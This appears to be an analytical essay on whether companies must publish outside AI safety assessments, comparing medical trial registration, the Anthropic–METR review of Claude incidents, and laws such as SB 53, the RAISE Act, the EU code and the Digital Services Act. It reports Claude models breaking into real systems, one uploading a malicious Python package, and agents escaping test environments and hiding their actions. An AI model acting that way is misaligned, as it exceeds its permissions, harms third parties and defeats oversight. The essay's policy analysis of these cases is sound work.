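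The model also leaves out risks of publishing that are unrelated to a report's score. A real report may contain trade secrets or help attackers, so a company may hide even a fairly good one. Readers who know this will judge silence less harshly, which makes it safer for companies with bad reports to stay silent too. Narrow redactions help because the company can remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest.

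A company can redact, summarise or delay a report instead of hiding it. A commitment to publish also doesn't address findings that the evaluator softened or never had time to make.

A report on AI risk can't be summarized in a single number. METR's reviews of Anthropic have combined sharp criticism of the evidence with agreement that the risk was low, and readers disagree about which part matters more. If readers can't tell how bad an unpublished report would have been, they can't judge how suspicious to be of its absence.

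### What medicine learned from hidden trials

Drug companies commission trials of their own products, and researchers have studied for decades what happens to the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records as a nearly complete list of the trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and 22 were not published.

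A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 51% had. The companies could not hide the trials from the FDA, but doctors did not know how many to expect. The 11 misleading articles also show why a promise to publish something is too weak, since an agreement has to protect the evaluator's conclusion as well as guarantee a report.

Sponsors often had contractual control over what researchers could publish. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement, approved by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those, the company had the right to reject or at least review the manuscript, and only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers.

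The figure of 393 includes both the power to reject a paper and the much milder right to read it first. More worryingly, of the 268 published trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could read, 197 were published without mentioning the agreement. In 25 cases the article suggested that the authors had worked without constraints, but in 18 of them the protocol contained some. AI evaluators who publish their terms in full are therefore doing what medical researchers often failed to do.

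Discontinued trials also often went unreported. Kasenda and colleagues had earlier followed 1,017 trials approved by the same committees, in *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (2014). Researchers stopped 253 early but told the ethics committee in only 96 cases. About 55% of the discontinued trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of the completed ones. The most common reason for stopping was that too few patients had joined, which is usually innocent. But a sponsor could have hidden a disappointing trial among these ordinary failures, so an agreement needs to require an announcement when work stops.

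Medical journals adopted a rule that AI evaluators could copy. From 2005, journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would consider a new trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. A company that wanted to publish a good result in these leading journals therefore had to let the public see that the trial was under way, though it could still leave a bad result unpublished.

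Registration may also make it harder for researchers to change their main outcome after seeing the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit in their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to declare that outcome in a public register beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Registration probably does not explain the whole drop, since other changes, such as better standard treatment for patients in the comparison groups, may have contributed.

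Deadlines have worked less well without enforcement. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to report results. Only 41% reported within the one-year limit, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. The law allowed large fines, but the government had not imposed any. Still, DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors that had not reported results, which nobody could do for commissioned AI assessments today.

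Medicine had a big advantage that AI lacks, because a company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug and so has to show the regulator its trials, even if it hides them from everyone else. A register of drug trials can be checked against those submissions. A register of AI assessments would have no comparable list to check against, so a company that failed to register an assessment might never be caught.

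### The investigation of the Claude incidents

The investigation that Anthropic and METR agreed on in September 2026 is the nearest thing to a current test of these ideas. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

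On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company was planning an independent review by METR. The company later signed an agreement.

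Anthropic gave METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The work is initially set to last eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. But under the written terms Anthropic could refuse an extension, so METR has less protection than if it could extend the work on its own.

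These terms settle what METR can look at and for how long. They are valuable, but they don't amount to a promise to publish or set a publication date. If METR began as soon as it signed, the first eight-week term ended by late November. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the incidents, but the list omits other things too, so this is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one. If a due date had been published, readers would know whether the report was late.

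The public announcement partly serves the purpose of a register, because people know the investigation exists and will ask why if no report appears. It also lets readers see what the investigation leaves out. The agreement covers four incidents but not a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. There may be a good reason for leaving it out, since an outside body had already reported it.

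The planned investigation was useful before it began. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, and they contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. An evaluator who asks a company for complete records can make it check them itself, even if the evaluator never publishes a report.

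Anthropic also changed its interpretation, and now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It considers the most worrying case to be the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

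This fits the prediction that a company has little reason to hide bad news when it expects an outsider to report it. But Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents a month before it announced any plan for a METR review, so the agreement can't explain that decision. The company may have wanted to be open, or to tell the story before anyone else did. It published detailed claims before METR reported, so readers will be able to compare the two accounts.

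### Shared terms and shared money

A single evaluator that insists on an advance commitment to publish may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they all asked for the same terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* is an invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, which planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations. A common standard could help even if no law required it, because a company would have to explain why it rejected terms that several evaluators considered normal. It would help much less if companies could easily find capable evaluators outside the network.

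Funding needs a similar arrangement. Charitable funding for outside assessments is unpredictable and too small, according to a proposal in Tech Policy Press. Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would pay into a common fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded.

A shared industry fund, like the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, would break the link between a company's payment and the report on that company, but it would not make evaluators independent of the industry. If the contributors chose the fund's managers, those managers might reject every application from an evaluator known for severe reports. The fund would be more independent if the companies committed their money for several years and had no vote on grants. It could also make registration and publication conditions of every grant. The fund could then demand an overdue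 report, which the public has no right to do.

### Would companies commission less?

Developers can reasonably object that if every adverse finding will become public, a cautious company may commission fewer assessments, and its models may be less safe because nobody looked for the problems. Or the company may keep commissioning assessments but limit them to questions on which it expects to do well.

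The model supports the first part of the objection. If a company can publish a good report and hide a bad one, and readers think there is a 50% chance that a report exists, they give a company with a report an average score of 0.59 and a company without one 0.41. Commissioning a report therefore raises a company's score by 0.17 on average. With compulsory publication, both averages are 0.5, so the public-relations benefit disappears. The company would still have other reasons to commission a report, such as finding faults before its customers do.

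Requiring companies to publish every report can still benefit the public, even if they commission fewer. In the example of 100 models, companies commissioned 50 reports and published 29. If they had to publish everything, the public would see fewer reports only if companies cut their commissions by more than 41%. The published reports would also include the least favorable ones. However, this count leaves out the faults that companies can fix after reading hidden reports, and fewer commissions would mean fewer of those fixes.

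A company's decision not to commission a report can also become informative. Companies often have a rough idea of how they would do, and those that expect to do badly have the most reason to avoid a public assessment. Once readers understand this, they will think worse of companies that are absent from the register, so companies that expect middling results will want to join. This pressure is weaker when a company's absence could have an innocent explanation. Few organisations can carry out a deep assessment, and the one a company asked may have been too busy. The evaluator could help by confirming publicly that it turned down the request because it lacked staff.

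The journal editors' rule suggests a compromise. Companies could still commission confidential assessments to find and fix faults, but could cite an outside assessment as evidence of safety only if they had registered it before it began. Evaluators could enforce this with contracts that bar a company from using their name otherwise. The company would lose only the ability to commission five assessments and advertise the best one. It could still test privately first and register an assessment once it expected to pass, but the registered result would be genuine, and readers would know that the company had not picked it from several.

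The worry about easy questions is harder to answer, because a company can keep its promise to publish by asking a trivial question and publishing the flattering answer. It helps if someone else writes the questions before the company needs them. On 28 July, two days before Anthropic disclosed its incidents, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer, along with the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. According to The Decoder, the questions include which models were involved, under what conditions the incident happened, and which safeguards were active. Readers can compare a commissioned investigation with this list and see which questions it skipped.

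The list should not fix every test in advance. An evaluator limited to the tests it registered could not follow up on a surprising result or do the open-ended research that Cotra recommends. An agreement can fix the main questions, let the evaluator add others, and require it to disclose which ones it added after seeing the data.

Companies could also commit in advance to which incidents trigger an outside investigation. METR's Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder, describes 44 cases of AI agents deliberately going against what their users wanted. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. A company that chooses freely among such incidents can have outsiders investigate only the mildest. Promising an investigation whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems would remove that choice, and the company would owe no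 investigation under the promise in years when this didn't happen.

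## What laws and public pledges require

A company can abandon or narrow a voluntary promise to publish an outside assessment much more easily than a legal duty. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that mention outside assessments, and six companies signed a pledge about them at the White House in 2026. Most of these measures don't require independent audits whose results the public can read.

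### Four separate duties

A rule about outside assessments can require a company to commission an assessment, disclose whether outsiders were involved, publish their findings, or give a regulator the full text.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system missed six of ten staged attacks. If the company only has to commission the test, it can keep the report private. If it only has to disclose that the test took place, it can write that "an outside evaluator tested our monitoring" and leave out the six misses. If it only has to submit the report to a regulator, the regulator learns about the misses but customers don't. A duty to publish outsiders' findings is useless if the company can avoid it by never inviting outsiders to test.

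The table sorts six sets of rules by these duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU's code of practice described here cover the most advanced AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act covers large online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software. The White House accord is the companies' pledge.

| Rule | Commission | Disclose | Publish findings | Full text to a regulator | Status in December 2026 |
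|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, the extent of outsiders' involvement | Summary of the company's own risk assessments | No, but the company must keep what it redacts for five years | In force |
| RAISE Act | No | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Usually, with two exceptions | To the regulator | Summary, where necessary | Yes | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
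| Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | Yes | Full audit report, with limited redactions | Yes | In force |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, within a year before use | Yes | Summary of results | No | In force |
| White House accord | Yes | No | No | No, reports go to the company's board | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

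The developer doesn't have to use third parties, but it must do what it promises in its framework. If it promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model, it breaks the law by skipping a test. Writing that it may consult outsiders when useful commits it to almost nothing, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer that wording. This may help to explain the weak wording on outside input in OpenAI's framework for Californian and European rules.

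When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish these summaries in a system card. It writes them itself, and the law gives evaluators no right to check them.

The duty covers assessments that the company carries out under its framework, so the summary has to mention the six missed attacks if the company classified the test as one of those assessments. If the company commissioned the test as a separate research project, it could argue that it has no duty to tell the public the result.

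A company doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it uses only internally. Giving an evaluator access to the model doesn't change this, because the act doesn't treat access given mainly for evaluation as a release. The company does send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

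SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the redacted text for five years. These rules apply to documents that the developer publishes to comply with the act. They don't clearly cover a report that an evaluator publishes under a private contract, such as METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

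Storing the unredacted document for five years preserves evidence for a later investigation, but nobody outside the company has to read it in the meantime. California could fix this with little extra work by requiring developers to send the document to the Office of Emergency Services, which already handles confidential summaries.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could indirectly protect an adverse finding, since a company that had received one would take a legal risk by publicly contradicting it.

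The ban would be hard to use, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows. The state's attorney general would have to argue that the statement, though true on Anthropic's best estimate, misled readers by leaving out the company's doubt, that the doubt was material to catastrophic risk, and that the wording was unreasonable or in bad faith. A company that said nothing about a finding would be even harder to prosecute, unless its silence made another statement misleading.

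Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A company that expects to lose a major customer over a damaging report might find the penalty affordable, though a public lawsuit would hurt it in other ways.

The act's whistleblower rules are stronger. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

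These provisions protect employees who report a problem to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct it. They don't protect an employee who speaks too freely to an outside evaluator such as METR, and contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. They don't protect evaluators either, because evaluators aren't employees.

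Even if a company blocks a report that reveals a serious danger, an employee on the safety team who has read it can take the information to the attorney general, who has the power to act. No contract can forbid this. The public might not hear of it, because such disclosures are also exempt from the public records law.

### The audit duties that disappeared

An August 2025 version of the California bill went further than the enacted law. It included a section on independent third-party audits, numbered 22757.14, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). In the enacted law, the section with that number deals with updating definitions.

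New York's law had a similar history. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have made large developers hire third-party auditors to verify compliance and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators removed its whistleblower protections in an earlier amendment, and the final version did not require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

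The rewritten act uses nearly the same words as SB 53 on outside evaluators, redactions and false statements, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can each carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to a developer's schedule for reporting its internal risks, whereas a developer in California can set any reasonable schedule itself. The department also has broad power to write further rules, so developers could face more requirements after the act takes effect.

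Removing the audit duty left both states dependent on what companies report about themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, warned that without strong outside verification California might enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for false statements, because an official who reads a polished summary has little reason to suspect something is missing. Whistleblowers may reveal some omissions, but only if an insider notices the problem and decides to risk speaking up.

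There was also a reasonable argument for waiting, since few organisations can assess an advanced model and no settled standard exists for judging their work. A legal duty to hire an auditor might have created a market in cheap, lenient audits, as one did for pollution audits in Gujarat. But evaluators have less reason to hire and train staff if no company has to use them, so enough auditors could take a long time to appear.

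A separate bill in the New York State Senate would restore part of the idea. Every year, a large developer would have to engage a "third party verifier" to report on its compliance with its own framework. The developer would choose the verifier, but could not choose an affiliate. Checking compliance is a narrower job than assessing danger. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, while a company with safer models could fail because it fell slightly short of more ambitious promises.

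### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused at the time, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

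The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

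The developer gives the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. It must normally submit this by the time it puts the model on the market, and without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Model Report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators. The developer must also justify its choice of evaluator or, if it didn't use one, explain why an exception applied.

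The AI Office can therefore compare the evaluator's words with the developer's summary, which no American regulator can do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the code respects existing confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator's contract with the developer can still restrict what it discloses. The code also lets evaluators control the publication of their findings. If an assessment ends before anyone writes a report, the developer has no report to attach.

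Developers publish a summarised version of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Officials in Brussels can therefore receive an adverse finding in full while European customers read one cautious paragraph about it. How well this works depends on whether the officials have the time and expertise to act on the finding rather than just file it.

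### How Europe audits online platforms

The EU already has a much stronger rule for online platforms and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company has met its obligations under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

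To keep audits independent, the act bars auditors that sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and it bars fees that depend on the result. If the auditor could not examine something, the report has to explain why. After any opinion that isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to write down how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

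The platform then has to publish the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and passages that could create security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each removal. The company therefore loses most of its control over publication, because it can't withhold the conclusion and has to justify its redactions to regulators who can read the full text.

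Platforms published their first audits in late 2024. The consulting firm FTI gave X, Elon Musk's social network, a negative overall opinion. X had chosen and paid FTI but still had to publish the result. Under SB 53, an AI developer that received an equally bad report on a new model could summarise it in its own words.

The system has weaknesses. Platforms still choose their auditors, so auditors still have a commercial reason to be lenient. An auditor who checks whether a company has carried out a required risk assessment may also say little about whether the service is dangerous. Verifying that a platform offers a complaints form is easier than verifying that an AI model won't deceive its developer, so a copy of this law for AI would probably produce many findings of the easier kind.

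### Hiring tools in New York City

A duty to publish works only if companies can't easily decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

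The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool that scores badly, so the main pressure on them comes from having to publish the results.

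In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check, as a job seeker would, whether 391 employers had posted the audits. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, for example as giving the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. An employer who says that a manager always considers the score along with other factors can decide that no audit is due. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

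Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers' discretion in deciding whether the law covers them could also explain this. Suppose 20 employers commission audits of borderline tools, and 12 get good results and 8 get bad ones. All 12 publish, but 7 of the other 8 decide that the law doesn't cover them and don't publish. Without any employer falsifying anything, the public sees 13 audits, and about 92% of them are good, compared with 60% of all 20.

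Officials did little to find out which explanation was correct. In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. This is unsurprising, since rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, and the city's helpline misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about the subject.

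AI developers have similar discretion. Under SB 53 they can influence which tests count as part of their framework, and under the European code they are the first to judge whether a new model is as safe as an older one. The European rule is harder to abuse because a developer that claims an exception must explain why to the AI Office. New York City could likewise have required employers that use scoring software but consider it exempt to say so in a short public statement, with the reason. Wright and colleagues could then have separated exempt employers from those that had ignored the law.

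### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

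The auditor reports to that committee, and none of the four layers includes publication. Sending a critical report to independent directors is better than sending it only to the managers it criticises. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they may have the same commercial reasons as the managers to keep the report private.

The pledge is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into laws later.

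*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may have no agreed standard to check the controls against.

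The deadline probably matters more for companies that have had little outside assessment, such as xAI, than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have embedded evaluators.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company could even have its safety controls judged by a firm that helped design them. The accord does have this gap, although Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict accreditation rules. Desai also wants evaluators to be free to report unfavourable findings, and reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly. These are sensible contract terms, and a company could adopt them without waiting for the government.

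A signatory could make its pledge to hire an auditor enforceable by copying it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise the company for breaking the pledge. A company that meant to keep it would lose little by doing this.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

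A law of this kind would answer part of Gyges's complaint that METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as the company allows, because a company could not end legally required access after a harsh report. The power to block training would also give findings consequences even if the public never read them, because the company would have to persuade an official as well as its own managers. The waiting period could give evaluators time to report before the decision their findings might change. In 2026, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came too late to do that.

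Evaluators with a legal right to enter a company could still work under a contract that lets the company remove any non-public information from their reports, and a government that received the reports could classify them. The law would also need to give evaluators a right to publish, with a short list of grounds for redaction.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies support rules because they can afford them and new competitors can't. It has some merit, because an assessment costs a small company proportionally more. If cooperating with evaluators costs $2 million in staff time, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion a year in revenue, but 0.4% for one with $500 million.

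Revenue thresholds answer much of this objection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from publishing frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, and a federal law could do the same. Whether the rules are good also doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. A rule that forces Anthropic to let its critics publish would burden Anthropic, whatever its effect on competitors.

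The charge is stronger when it concerns who writes the standards. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If those standards required evaluators to accept an approval right, or recognised only a few firms that the largest companies already use, they would protect the incumbents from competitors and criticism. Having a public body set the standards, after hearing from evaluators and smaller developers, would reduce that danger.

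The Digital Services Act is the only rule or proposal covered here that requires a company to publish an outside auditor's full conclusions. To apply its publication rules to AI, the law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since some of the most serious findings may concern those. It would also have to let the regulator approve a delay, with a set end date, when a finding could help an attacker.
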